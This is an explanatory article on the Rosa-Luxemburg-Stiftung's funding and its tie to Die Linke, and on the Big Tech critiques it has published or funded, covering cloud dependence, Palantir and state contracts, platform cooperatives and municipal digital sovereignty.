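# The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung on Big Tech: its critique and its proposals for democratic control

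## The foundation, its tie to Die Linke and the basic concepts

The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (Rosa Luxemburg Foundation) is a German political education organization close to Die Linke, a democratic socialist party. It holds seminars and conferences, awards scholarships, maintains offices abroad and publishes studies. Since 2016, some of this work has dealt with Big Tech, a loose name for the largest technology companies, chiefly Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the foundation's publications also include SpaceX and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces.

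East German academics founded the organization in 1990. It was close to the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party and a forerunner of Die Linke. The foundation's *35 Years of the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung* recounts that members settled on its name only in 1999. Rosa Luxemburg was a Polish-Jewish Marxist who opposed the First World War and was murdered by soldiers in Berlin in January 1919. The organization also began receiving public money in 1999, because the PDS had won 5.1 percent of the vote in the 1998 federal election.

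### What a party-affiliated foundation is

Most parties with a lasting place in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, have a foundation of this kind, such as the Social Democrats' Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Greens' Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. The word "foundation" is misleading for nearly all of them. A foundation is usually funded by the returns on an endowment, but the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung has no endowment. It is legally a registered association with at most 150 voting members, funded mainly by federal grants. The interior ministry pays for its work inside Germany, the development ministry and the Foreign Office for its work abroad, and the research ministry for its scholarships.

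For decades the Bundestag granted this money through the budget, without a separate law on who should get it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared that practice unconstitutional on 22 February 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Stiftungsfinanzierungsgesetz* (2023), an expert statement for a parliamentary hearing, the court reasoned that the grants affect the parties' equal chances, so parliament itself must set general criteria for them.

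The Bundestag passed the Foundation Financing Act on 10 November 2023 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt*, 2023). To qualify for federal funding, a foundation and a party must recognize each other, and a party can recognize only one foundation. The party must have entered the Bundestag as a full parliamentary group for at least three terms in a row, though a foundation that has already been funded for two terms can keep its funding if the party is absent for one. The foundation must also give reason to expect that it will actively support the free democratic order and international understanding. A funded foundation must publish an annual report, submit to an outside audit and name anyone who donates more than 10,000 euros in a year.

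The same law requires each foundation to be independent of its party "legally and in fact" and to keep a proper distance from it. A second hearing paper from the Bundestag traces this rule, the *Distanzgebot*, to an earlier Constitutional Court judgment that required the foundations to act on their own responsibility and with an open mind. Without the rule, a foundation could write a party's leaflets or pay its campaign staff, indirectly giving the party more public money than the rules on party funding allow.

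According to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, the rule means that a foundation may not work directly for its party. Its courses must be open to all citizens, and its libraries and academic publications to anyone interested. The anniversary book carries a notice against using it in election campaigns.

The foundation does aim to advise Die Linke. It set up its Institute for Critical Social Analysis in 2008 to serve as a think tank for the party. Dagmar Enkelmann, who chaired the foundation for a decade until 2022, oversaw a handbook for people considering posts in government and thought that policy advice to the party had been neglected for far too long. People also move between the two organizations: Ines Schwerdtner and Jan van Aken had both worked for the foundation before Die Linke elected them as its co-chairs in 2024. The anniversary book acknowledges that the rules have "grey areas" and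 that successive leaders have used them to varying degrees. In the foundation's March 2025 interview *It's a Huge Relief*, executive director Daniela Trochowski said that the foundation's studies should have an effect on society and "strategically support Die Linke".

The separation is strict for money and instructions but much looser for ideas. It is hard to establish how many of the foundation's ideas the party adopts. Dieter Klein, an economist who helped shape the foundation from its early days, remembered periods of direct access to the party leadership and others with no influence in either direction. He thought that documenting the foundation's contributions to party policy would take more detailed historical work. When a demand about technology appears first in a foundation study and later in a party programme, the party may have taken it from the foundation, or both may have taken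 it from the same outside debate.

### Votes, money and staff

By law, the foundation's share of the federal money depends on Die Linke's average result over the last four federal elections, relative to those of the other parties with an eligible foundation. Die Linke won 11.9 percent of the vote in 2009, 8.6 in 2013, 9.2 in 2017 and 4.9 in 2021, a mean of 8.65 percent. In February 2025 it won 8.8 percent, far more than the 3 percent or so at which it had polled for two years. The mean still fell to roughly 7.9 percent, because the record result of 2009 dropped out of the calculation.

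The foundation's share therefore fell after a success, from around 9.9 percent to 8.49 percent according to Trochowski. Trochowski also gave a second cause, which is that the foundation close to the far-right AfD is now included in the division, lowering every other foundation's share. Scholarship money is divided slightly differently, since the law permits a deviation of up to three percentage points. A government table in Bundestag records lists the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's share of this money as 12.9 percent instead of 9.9 percent, a gain of 3.3 million euros.

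The federal government paid the foundation 74.3 million euros in 2024, up from 2.1 million in 1999. Federal funding peaked in 2019 at 78.5 million, including 8 million for the foundation's new building. In October 2024 the foundation employed 289 people, 39 of them posted abroad and 26 in regional offices in Germany. This excludes the local staff of its 26 international offices and the employees of its branches in the German states. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) also reports about 1,000 current scholarship holders. The foundation was already cutting back in 2024. Talks between management and staff that year started from the assumption that 80 full-time posts would have to go by January 2026, and both sides tried to reduce that number after the election.

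### How work on technology comes about

The foundation's board has set five priorities: diagnosis of the times and socialist strategy, climate justice, social rights and trade unions, the fight against the right, and peace. Technology is not among them, but several departments and offices deal with Big Tech, usually as part of broader work.

The Berlin headquarters hosts talks and publishes studies, podcasts, comments and *LuXemburg*, a magazine for left-wing analysis and strategy. The New York office, which opened in November 2012, has published English-language studies by outside authors, some in a series on cities. The Brussels office is close to the EU institutions that write the rules for digital markets, but its programme is much wider than digital policy. In April 2022, for instance, it held a conference on a Global Green New Deal.

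The foundation also gives small grants to outside groups. In 2019 it approved 153 of 460 applications in its main scheme for external projects and awarded a total of 335,000 euros. In 2023 it approved 59 of 195 and spent just under 110,000 euros, or less than 1,900 euros per project. A grant of that size can help with an event or a print run but is too small to fund a research programme.

The work on Big Tech under the foundation's name, or with its money, includes:

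- **January 2016:** The New York office publishes *Platform Cooperativism* by Trebor Scholz, a scholar of digital labour.
- **2018:** The same office publishes Morozov and Bria's *Rethinking the Smart City*, a study of urban technology and the fifth title in its City Series. Evgeny Morozov is a writer on digital capitalism; Francesca Bria was then chief technology officer of Barcelona's city council.
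- **5 March 2025:** The economist Cecilia Rikap of University College London speaks in the foundation's Berlin library about the largest technology companies and their control of knowledge. The announcement, the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's *Monopoly of the Tech Giants* (2025), describes the evening as a live recording of Jan Groos's podcast *Future Histories*.
- **After July 2025:** The foundation helps to fund the launch of a research project on technology companies and the American state, and publishes a comment about it by the project's lead researcher, Bria, in *The Authoritarian Stack*. A stack is the set of layers that make up a digital system, from chips and data centres up to applications.
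- **16 November 2026:** The date of a Berlin discussion, on the foundation's calendar, about Indian students who work in the platform economy.

### Whose opinion is it?

Nearly all these authors work outside the foundation and have their own posts and projects. When Bria writes "what we call the 'Authoritarian Stack'", the "we" is her team of researchers, journalists and technologists. Her text mentions the foundation only in a single line at the end, as a source of financial support. A commissioned or hosted text is best read as the view of the person who signed it. The foundation's decision to publish, fund or host it is evidence only that people there thought it worth spreading, so disagreement between two of its authors doesn't make the foundation's own position inconsistent.

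The foundation does sometimes take positions in its own name. It condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a breach of international law, and in February 2024 its chair and executive director signed a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and the release of the hostages. The foundation's page of news and statements about itself has nothing similar on Big Tech, but it holds only seven items, from April 2022 to December 2025, so a statement may well exist elsewhere. Without such a statement, it is safest to attribute each claim about Big Tech to its author.

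### Platforms, network effects and lock-in

Three terms come up throughout this literature. They can all be explained with one example, a small firm that makes bicycle lamps and sells most of them through Amazon's marketplace.

The marketplace is a *platform*, a digital service that connects groups of users, here buyers and sellers, and sets the terms of their dealings. Amazon decides what commission the firm pays, where the lamps appear in the search results, how returns work and on what grounds a seller loses its account, without needing to own the lamps. An ordinary shop that buys lamps from the firm and resells them is not a platform, because the shop is the firm's customer.

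The lamp maker sells on Amazon because the buyers are there, and the buyers are there because so many sellers are. This is a *network effect*: a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. In a messaging app the effect is direct, since every new member is one more person to write to. In a marketplace it works between buyers and sellers. Another lamp maker on Amazon competes with the first, but the wider choice draws more cyclists, and more cyclists draw more lamp makers. A new marketplace starts without buyers or sellers, even if it has better software and lower fees.

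*Lock-in* means that existing users stay because they would lose too much money, data or contacts by leaving. Over the years the lamp firm has gained several hundred customer reviews and a good position in the search results, but it cannot take either to another site. It also has no mailing list, despite having sent out thousands of parcels, because Amazon bars sellers from using buyers' details for their own marketing.

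An invented example shows what this is worth to the platform. Suppose the firm sells 800 lamps a month on Amazon at 30 euros each. Amazon takes 15 percent, or 4.50 euros, and the firm keeps 6 euros per lamp after its other costs, which comes to 4,800 euros a month. If it left, 200 of those buyers would follow it to its own web shop. Without the commission it would keep 10.50 euros per lamp (ignoring the cost of running the shop), but only 2,100 euros in total, so it stays. Amazon could raise its charge by up to 3.37 euros per lamp, to more than a quarter of the price, before the firm would do better by leaving.

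If the firm could take its reviews and its customers' addresses with it, and 400 buyers followed instead of 200, it would earn 4,200 euros on its own. Amazon's room for an increase would then shrink from 3.37 euros to 75 cents. The difference of 2.62 euros is due to lock-in. The remaining 75 cents come from the network effect, because the other 400 buyers prefer to shop where all the other sellers are, and transferring data wouldn't change that.

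In practice, many firms sell on several marketplaces at once, which weakens each marketplace's power over them, and a buyer can usually switch shops far more easily than a seller can move a business. Sellers also differ in how much they depend on a marketplace. A firm that makes a tenth of its sales on Amazon can absorb a fee increase that would ruin a firm that makes nine tenths of its sales there.

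## How the foundation's authors explain the power of Big Tech

Cecilia Rikap, an economist who spoke at the foundation in March 2025, studies how start-ups, universities and even large corporations depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing power and for software whose workings they cannot inspect. She calls such providers *intellectual monopolies* because their lasting control of knowledge and data lets them collect income from what others create.

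Two other accounts focus more on the state. Felix Maschewski and Anna-Verena Nosthoff wrote in the foundation's magazine *LuXemburg* about technology companies moving into health care during the pandemic. Francesca Bria's *Authoritarian Stack* describes a takeover of the American state.

### Intellectual monopoly

An inventor usually earns an extra profit until competitors copy the invention or find a better one. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a May 2024 report from the think tank Common Wealth, Rikap argues that the largest technology companies can make this profit last. They keep data and algorithms secret and patent other knowledge, although many outsiders helped to produce it. Rikap calls this income an intellectual *rent*. She also compares the fees for cloud computing (storage and processing power in someone else's data centre) to the rent a landowner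 charges.

Suppose a start-up wants to sell software that reads X-ray images. It supplies the idea and the programmers and bears most of the risk, but it cannot afford a data centre. It rents processors and storage from a cloud provider, so it pays according to use instead of making a huge initial investment. The provider may also buy a stake in the start-up and pay partly in cloud credits, which the start-up spends on the provider's machines.

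As an investor, the provider hears early what the start-up is working on and can talk directly to its founder. As a supplier, it learns what such customers need and can turn that into a product for everyone else. The start-up learns much less in return. It can use the provider's ready-made AI models, but it sees only their output, not the code. If it sells its X-ray software through the provider's marketplace, it pays a fee on every sale and follows the marketplace's rules. The provider can therefore steer the start-up without owning it, much as a hotel chain steers a franchise holder.

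Rikap adds that the provider's models improve by processing customers' data. This is the weakest step in the argument, because business cloud contracts often forbid the provider from training shared models on a customer's data without permission.

Rikap's main example is OpenAI. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in the company in 2019, and OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had the technology behind ChatGPT months before the public did. It also used OpenAI's demands to develop a standard training service, which it now sells to others. Rikap calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite", but the tie seems looser than that. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and five days later he was back at OpenAI. Microsoft's stake had not prevented the dismissal, but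 its job offer helped make the board's decision hard to sustain.

A university laboratory contributes research, rather than a product, to a Big Tech company. Its staff may receive cloud credits, or work part-time for the company while keeping their academic posts, and they publish papers with the company's researchers. Rikap's *Intellectual monopolization on steroids* (2024) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft co-author 80 to 90 percent of their publications with others but share ownership of only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of their patents.

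The gap is striking, but the two figures do not track the same research. Companies also patent inventions that no university helped develop, and their rivals can read the joint papers too. To show that companies appropriate university research, one would have to trace individual joint papers to patents that a company holds alone.

Rikap reports that by October 2023 Alphabet was among the five largest investors in 859 start-ups, and Microsoft in 590. That year Amazon held 32 to 34 percent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 22 percent and Google 11 percent, or about two thirds between them. These market shares are now three years old, and Microsoft and Google were growing faster than Amazon at the time.

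Rikap's latest version of the theory, *The Rulers*, published in August 2026, extends the argument from start-ups to giants such as Disney, Nike and Walmart, which depend on the three cloud companies to use AI. According to the publisher's description, the book draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open-source software, AI conferences and patents. Christiaens argues in a review, *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, that the book is new in the kind of control it describes. An older industrial monopoly tried to own its whole supply chain, whereas Alphabet coordinates many organizations that are independent in name.

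A rival explanation is that the big clouds are simply better and cheaper. A provider with millions of customers can keep its machines constantly busy and spread the cost of security and maintenance. Rikap accepts part of this. She writes that renting computing power lowers the barriers for new firms, but also that it makes them "endless rent payers" from the start. Her comparison with land fit the situation in 2021, when the three companies' investment in their clouds equalled only 9 to 12 percent of cloud revenue. In 2024 they invested more than 200 billion dollars in data centres, so a larger part of the customer's bill now covers real costs.

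Rikap's evidence that firms depend on Big Tech is also incomplete. In January 2023, Amazon's cloud marketplace had 6,783 registered partners, and 2,374 companies offered just one service there. In the Common Wealth report, Rikap infers that most of these firms depend on Big Tech for their entire turnover. But a listing on Amazon does not show where else a firm sells, and the partners include IBM and Hitachi.

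In a June 2025 briefing listed on Common Wealth's *AI & Tech* page, Rikap argued that competition between AI developers favours the American companies that dominate the cloud. A customer who switches models may still rent the same company's computers to run the new one. This was Rikap's answer to the objection that such competition undermines the theory, particularly since the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models. The answer holds when customers run the new model on one of the three big clouds, but not when they run it on their own machines.

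### Entering health care in an emergency

In *Big Tech und die Pandemie* (2021), the cultural scholar Maschewski and the philosopher Nosthoff argue that years of cuts had left health services short of staff, so technology companies could present themselves as rescuers and take on public tasks without a democratic decision.

Their most detailed case is Verily, Alphabet's health company. In March 2020 Verily and Google set up a website that helped American states and regions organize coronavirus tests, and then opened drive-through test sites with local authorities. Nearly 1.7 million people had taken a test through the programme by February 2021. Verily invited participants to join its studies of immunity. It also began to sell employers a service called Healthy at Work, in which staff fill in a daily symptom questionnaire and the employer can monitor their health and vaccination status. Google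 had previously needed partnerships with health providers to obtain patient data, but Alphabet was now becoming a health provider itself.

Maschewski and Nosthoff describe a different form of power, *infrastructural power*, in which companies set the framework within which governments act. They apply the term to contact tracing. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a shared interface that let phones register nearby phones by Bluetooth, and nearly all of Europe's national warning apps eventually used it. A government could write its own app, but the two companies controlled the phones' operating systems and so decided what that app could do.

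This is their strongest example, because governments had no practical way to bypass the two companies. However, it is a poor example of surveillance, because the interface kept the data anonymous and on users' phones instead of collecting it in one place. The objection is therefore to who made the decision rather than to the result.

The evidence on Facebook and Amazon is thinner. Facebook recruited users for a symptom survey that more than 50,000 people answered every day, but the data went to two universities, not Facebook. The company also published maps of people's movements, though Maschewski and Nosthoff note that there was little proof that these helped. Amazon opened an online pharmacy, tested a medical service called Amazon Care on its employees around Seattle, and sold Halo, a wristband that analysed the wearer's voice and body fat. Much of this part of the essay relies on the companies'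 own announcements and slogans, which show what they hoped to do more than how much power they had.

The authors concede that the companies' help was understandable in a pandemic and perhaps necessary. They worry about what remains afterwards, and the record on that is mixed. Amazon closed Amazon Care at the end of 2022 and withdrew Halo in 2023, but in 2023 it also bought One Medical, a chain of doctors' practices.

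Palantir's experience in Britain fits the argument better. Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025) recounts that the government gave the company access to public data during a national emergency. In November 2023 Palantir won a contract to build a data platform for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. At 330 million pounds, it was the largest technology contract the NHS had awarded, according to the London Review of Books' *Collective Property, Private Control*.

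### The Authoritarian Stack

For Bria, contracts like this one belong to a political project. Bria describes a coalition of billionaires and investors around Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. In her account they are turning functions of the state into private services. The project's map divides this system into five layers:

- **Doctrine:** beliefs that justify the project, such as the "Dark Enlightenment", a current of thought hostile to democracy.
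- **Regulation:** the rules under which the companies operate.
- **Capital:** the money of founders and venture capital funds.
- **Infrastructure:** the technical systems that the state comes to need.
- **Key sectors:** fields such as defence, aerospace and energy.

The project's website also names five "domains" (data, defence, space, energy and money), which are the state functions at stake rather than layers of the system. Extracts in Engage!'s blog post *The Authoritarian Stack 2* (2025) explain how the layers reinforce one another. Ideology justifies investment, and investment buys influence over the state. The state then awards contracts that pay for infrastructure it soon cannot do without, and the profits fund more ideology.

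The study appeared on 3 November 2025. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Social Democrats' foundation, says its Future of Work programme funded the study, and its page on Bria's project lists 245 actors, thousands of verified connections and 45 billion dollars in documented financial flows. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung helped to pay for the launch and is listed as a supporter in the project's credits. A week after publication, the German Missions in Canada presented the project on a government website in *Silicon Valley's New Empires* (2025), which gives the number of actors as more than 250.

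Each connection on the map comes with evidence, and the team tagged every actor and connection by layer. The connections include capital flows, government contracts, ideological alliances and what Bria calls institutional capture. A payment is a matter of record, but identifying an "ideological alliance" requires judgement, and describing a tie as "capture" is already a conclusion. Bria does not explain in the text how strong a tie had to be to be included.

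### What a map of links can show

A link shows that two actors have dealings with each other, but not which of them gets its way. Thiel put 15 million dollars into J.D. Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, and Vance is now vice-president. The donation is good evidence that Thiel supported Vance, and it probably gave Thiel access, but it does not show that Vance follows Thiel's wishes.

Contracts can make governments and companies dependent on each other. Palantir, for example, earned 54 percent of its 2025 revenue of 4.8 billion dollars from governments, according to *Palantir, a Big Tech company at the heart of the Trump administration*.

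Selection is also a problem, because the team mapped a network it had already identified and could therefore expect to find well-connected actors. A map of Boeing, Lockheed Martin, retired generals and campaign donations would probably look dense too. Bria argues that the new formation is faster, more international and more ideologically united than the Cold War arms industry. Testing that claim would require a map of the older network made by the same rules.

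A supplier's control over an agency is clearest when the two want different things. Bria claims that Palantir's software determines what federal agencies can see and decide, which would give the company this kind of control. But her most concrete example is a set of leaked messages in which Palantir engineers help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people marked for deportation. This may be just as alarming as a company ruling the state, but here Palantir is carrying out the government's policy, with some enthusiasm.

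### The Army contract and Thiel's words

Bria's text opens with a 10-billion-dollar contract between the US Army and Palantir from July 2025. She writes that the Army "quietly signed" it, handing the company control of systems for battlefield intelligence, logistics, homeland security and immigration.

The U.S. Army (2025) announced the deal on the day of the award, so it was not especially quiet. The 10 billion dollars is the most that the Army and other defence agencies may spend on Palantir's products over up to ten years, and the announcement explicitly rules out any "specific obligations or commitments". A contract record, HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039* (2025), shows that the government had committed 13.8 million dollars, about 0.14 percent of the ceiling, by 20 August 2025. That was three weeks into the contract, so the sum will have grown. Immigration control does not belong in the description,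 because ICE is part of a different department and has its own 30-million-dollar contract with Palantir, which Bria also describes.

Neither Bria's text nor the funder's summary breaks down the total of 45 billion dollars, which would mean much less if it counted maximum amounts as money actually paid.

Other details of the contract support Bria's argument. The Army awarded it without competition, on the grounds that only one company could supply the product. A buyer who believes that is in a weak position, whatever the contract's ceiling. The contract also merged 75 existing ones, so the Army already relied heavily on Palantir before it signed.

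The Army explains its Palantir contract as ordinary procurement that brings volume discounts, faster purchases and an end to reseller fees. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) likewise describes a change in how the Army buys software, four months after it cancelled plans for another 10-billion-dollar purchase. In March 2026 the Army gave a similar contract to the drone maker Anduril (U.S. Army, 2026). This looks like a new routine, but it fits Bria's explanation equally well, because Anduril is also in the network Bria describes.

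Bria also quotes Thiel as declaring that "freedom and democracy are no longer compatible". The line comes from Thiel's 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*. An open letter by European organizations, Global Justice Now's *No place for Palantir in a democratic Europe!* (2026), is closer to the original, in which Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". Bria's version keeps the meaning but presents his personal belief as fact, and it should not be in quotation marks.

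The context is a bigger difficulty for Bria's argument, because Thiel's essay recommended escaping from politics into cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea. The essay is evidence of contempt for democracy, but not of a plan to take over the state. A 22-point text that Palantir published on X in April 2026 supports the argument better. In *Palantir's 'Manifesto' and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, Görgen (2026) writes that Palantir calls on the technology elite to take part in defending the United States and dismisses ethical debate about military technology as theatre.

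### Can governments still refuse?

The project's website warns that the change becomes "irreversible" once Palantir is indispensable, according to extracts in (Roughly) Daily's *What wonder that gigantic corporations employ their enormous wealth*. Events in Europe have begun to test this claim about lock-in.

Journalists led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money found Palantir contracts worth 1.4 billion euros across Europe, and business with at least 11 national governments. *'A new kind of power'* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) also reports several refusals. Switzerland's military repeatedly turned Palantir down on security grounds. Denmark dropped a large purchase after President Trump's threats against Greenland, although talks were well advanced. London's City Hall blocked a 50-million-pound police contract. Spain is declining to renew its government's only contract with Palantir.

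Most of these cases show that a government can decide not to buy. Lock-in is about how hard it is to leave, and only Spain's decision is relevant to that. The NHS platform will be a harder test, now that its contract is up for renewal and the British government is considering domestic alternatives. Hospitals were apparently not yet dependent on the platform in 2025. According to the project's website, by May of that year the government was paying the consultancy KPMG 8 million pounds to encourage them to adopt it.

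Palantir defends itself by pointing to the quality of its product. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders in summer 2026 that Europe would have "rampant terrorism" without it, and in November accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from the company. Karp has an obvious interest in saying so, but Oren (2026), in *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*, also sees a real choice between proven military software and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Bria answers that efficiency is the wrong standard because whoever builds and owns infrastructure shapes what a society can decide. That is a reason to accept a worse product for a time, but it leaves open how much worse a product a hospital or an army should accept.

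Rikap and Bria disagree about Palantir's position. In Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), Rikap lists it among companies that depend on the tech giants' money or clouds. She also says the alliance between Washington and the technology companies began long before Trump's second term, and calls the two sides "frenemies" who sometimes strengthen and sometimes weaken each other. If she is right, a European government that replaced Palantir with a local firm running on Amazon's cloud would keep most of its dependence on the tech giants.

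## Cooperative and public ownership of digital infrastructure

A government that stops using Palantir still needs a software supplier, and must consider who should own it. The foundation has published or funded several proposals on this question. Trebor Scholz wants platforms to belong to the people who work on them. Morozov and Bria propose city governments as owners, as does a 2021 study of transport apps. Bria has since called for public infrastructure on a European scale. Cecilia Rikap and others have a rival European plan, which the foundation did not publish.

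### Platforms owned by their workers

Uber's drivers bring the cars, the fuel and the labour, and the company supplies an app that matches them with passengers. Scholz (2016), in *Platform Cooperativism*, proposes to copy such technology and put it under democratic ownership. He describes six types of platform, some of them still imaginary when he wrote:

- marketplaces that belong to the people who trade or work on them, such as Fairmondo, a German alternative to Amazon and eBay that then had 2,000 members
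- city-owned platforms, such as "Munibnb", an idea for a holiday rental site that many cities would run together
- platforms whose owners both produce and use the content, such as the photographers' cooperative Stocksy
- union-backed platforms, which grew out of work with taxi drivers in Denver and Newark
- cooperatives inside an existing company, in which Uber's drivers would run their own businesses on Uber's technology
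- shared technical protocols that let drivers and passengers deal with each other without a company in the middle

His ten principles begin with common ownership, decent pay and open handling of data. Workers should have a say in the software from the start, receive recognition for their work and get an explanation if they lose their account. They should also be free from excessive monitoring and able to log off. No single platform can deliver the other two principles: laws that protect cooperatives, and sick pay, holidays and insurance that follow a worker from job to job.

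More than 2,500 drivers launched the Drivers Cooperative in New York in 2021. Every driver who signed up received one share and one vote, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). A similar cooperative in Colorado, which High Country News profiled in 2024, charges $300 for an ownership share, and drivers make up its board. Both cooperatives pay their running costs from a commission on fares.

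How much a driver gains by working for a cooperative instead of Uber depends heavily on the city. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo 2025), a fact sheet from an American labour advocacy group, cites an estimate that Uber kept 42 percent of fares at the end of 2024. The Colorado cooperative keeps 20 percent and generally charges 5 to 10 percent less. In New York, the UCLA Labor Center found that Uber and Lyft together took 20.7 percent in April 2022. The cooperative there takes 15 percent and charges 5 percent less than Uber, according to the Aspen Institute's *Erik Forman, Co-Founder, The Drivers Cooperative*.

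| | Passenger pays | Platform keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, average estimate | $40.00 | $16.80 | $23.20 |
| Colorado cooperative, fare 10 percent lower | $36.00 | $7.20 | $28.80 |
| Uber and Lyft, New York | $40.00 | $8.28 | $31.72 |
| New York cooperative | $38.00 | $5.70 | $32.30 |

The Colorado driver gets $5.60 more, or 24 percent, and the New York driver gets 58 cents more. Forman says his cooperative pays drivers 30 percent more than Uber does, but at these prices that would be true only if Uber took about 38 percent of the fare.

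New York's minimum pay rules for app drivers probably explain much of the difference. When they took effect in February 2019, the companies' cut was 9 percent. At that rate, the driver would get $36.40 from the same trip, more than the cooperative offers.

A cooperative could not pass all of Uber's cut on to drivers, because it has many of the same costs. On one pay statement that Ocampo reproduces, Uber put its own share at 17 percent and the driver's at 45, and assigned the remaining 38 percent to taxes and operating expenses. Drivers also have to pay for their cars, whoever owns the app. In *Top Dead Center*, Forman puts these expenses at half of what drivers in New York earn.

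The bigger problem is finding passengers. In spring 2026 the Colorado cooperative had roughly 1,200 drivers and 2,000 rides a month, according to local reporting quoted by GEO, a publication on cooperatives. With fewer than two rides a month, at 5.60 dollars a ride, the average driver would need more than two and a half years to earn back the 300-dollar share.

Technical faults also led the Colorado cooperative to suspend service in April 2025, after launching its app in September 2024, according to Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services*. Westword reported that notifications failed and the maps were inaccurate. Service resumed in July 2025 through a partnership with TADA, a Singaporean company, so the driver-owned business relies on an outside firm for its technology.

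Scholz had foreseen this. A ride service needs separate apps for drivers and passengers, each in an iPhone and an Android version, and developers have to keep updating all four. He warned that a single round of crowdfunding could not pay for that and proposed a consortium to maintain free software for many cooperatives. Forman explains that cooperatives cannot raise money as start-ups usually do, by selling shares to investors, because they could lose the worker control they exist to provide.

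India's Bharat Taxi grew much faster with support from the state. Eight national cooperative institutions, including a government-owned development bank, founded it. By 25 July 2026 it had registered nearly 800,000 drivers and about 4.1 million customers, according to an official fact sheet reported in IANS's *Bharat Taxi signs up nearly 8 lakh drivers, 41 lakh customers* (2026). Registrations don't show how many trips each driver gets. Drivers can buy shares and have reserved seats on the board, which gives them less control than a board made up of drivers would. The service takes no commission, so it has to cover its costs in some other way. The minister Amit Shah promised drivers zero commission at the Pune launch, according to Bhatkhande, in *Bharat Taxi Launched In Pune*, and the cooperative aims to operate nationwide by 2029.

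Rosa Luxemburg herself was sceptical of workers' cooperatives. She thought their members would have to act as their own capitalist employer, so the cooperative would usually either become an ordinary company or dissolve. Scholz quotes her and concedes that most American worker cooperatives did not succeed, but he replies that a cooperative can stay small, serve a niche and still give its members steadier work. He is less convincing when he suggests that cooperatives could run on a 10 percent profit and undercut Uber, which he says takes 20 to 30 percent "as profit". That figure was Uber's commission, and the company was losing money at the time.

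### Technological sovereignty and Barcelona

A city government already has a budget and buys technology, so it does not have to start from nothing as the drivers did. Morozov and Bria want cities to use that position to gain *technological sovereignty*, more commonly called *digital sovereignty*. This is the ability of a public body or a society to decide on the technology it depends on.

Morozov and Bria describe the "smart city" as an economic programme as much as a technical one. Since the late 1970s, cities have increasingly had to compete for investment. When budgets shrank, companies offered them sensors and software, promising similar services for less money. Morozov and Bria argue that cities that accepted also handed over the management of infrastructure. IBM helped popularize the term "smart city" while it was moving from selling hardware and software to selling services.

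They argue that systems designed around selling data and outsourcing services make it harder for a city to choose a different policy later, though they do not claim that technology causes privatization by itself. This seems right. Suppose a company runs a city's parking sensors for ten years and keeps both the data and the software. A competitor bidding for the next contract has to start without either, so the first company can ask a high price.

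Their alternative combines three measures. Under a *data commons*, the data that residents generate is a shared resource, with public rules for access. Open-source software can be inspected, changed and reused by anyone, so another contractor can take over the parking system. Procurement rules require the city to include both conditions in the contract. The city and its residents would control the data, elected councils and public consultations would set the rules, and taxpayers would cover most of the cost.

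Bria tried this as Barcelona's chief technology officer. The city required Vodafone to hand over data from its municipal contract every month in machine-readable form. It also planned to spend 70 percent of its new software budget on open-source products. Nearly 40,000 people helped draw up the city's plan for 2016 to 2019, many of them through Decidim, an open-source website for proposals and debates. In DECODE, an EU-funded project, residents tested tools for deciding who could see their data, including readings from noise sensors in their homes.

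Decidim has lasted best. It remained in use after Bria left in 2019 and Mayor Ada Colau was defeated in 2023. Helsinki adopted it, and the EU used it for the Conference on the Future of Europe. DECODE ended in 2019 after a series of pilots. The open-source spending target applied to new software, so the many older systems had to be replaced separately.

Decidim's survival is an achievement, but the platform mainly changed how the city consults people. Morozov and Bria themselves set a higher standard when they wrote that there is little point in freeing a city from Cisco and IBM if it has already surrendered to Google and Uber. Procurement clauses cannot meet that standard, because residents use Google and Uber without the city signing a contract.

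### Municipal mobility platforms

In their 2021 mobility study, Dominik Piétron, Anouk Ruhaak and Valentin Niebler compare private apps that combine several forms of transport, such as Google Maps, Moovit and FreeNow, with platforms run by public transport companies. They wrote the 80-page policy study for the foundation's Institute for Critical Social Analysis and the German branch of Attac, a network critical of globalization.

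Attac's press release *Mobilitätsplattformen gehören in öffentliche Hand* (2021) summarizes two arguments against the private apps. The first is that most sharing services put additional vehicles on the road, and private ride services compete with buses and trains. The second is that the companies use travel data for profit without public control. The press release says that private services contribute hardly anything to climate goals, social balance or data protection. Piétron himself is more cautious about the environmental effects, calling the benefits of private services "disputed".

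The study recommends that municipalities run their own platforms and decide which services appear there. For someone in a village who needs to reach a hospital, a municipal app could show the next train and book a shared minibus to the station, whereas a ride-hailing app earns money if that person takes a car all the way. Local authorities would own and fund the platform and answer to voters for how it is run.

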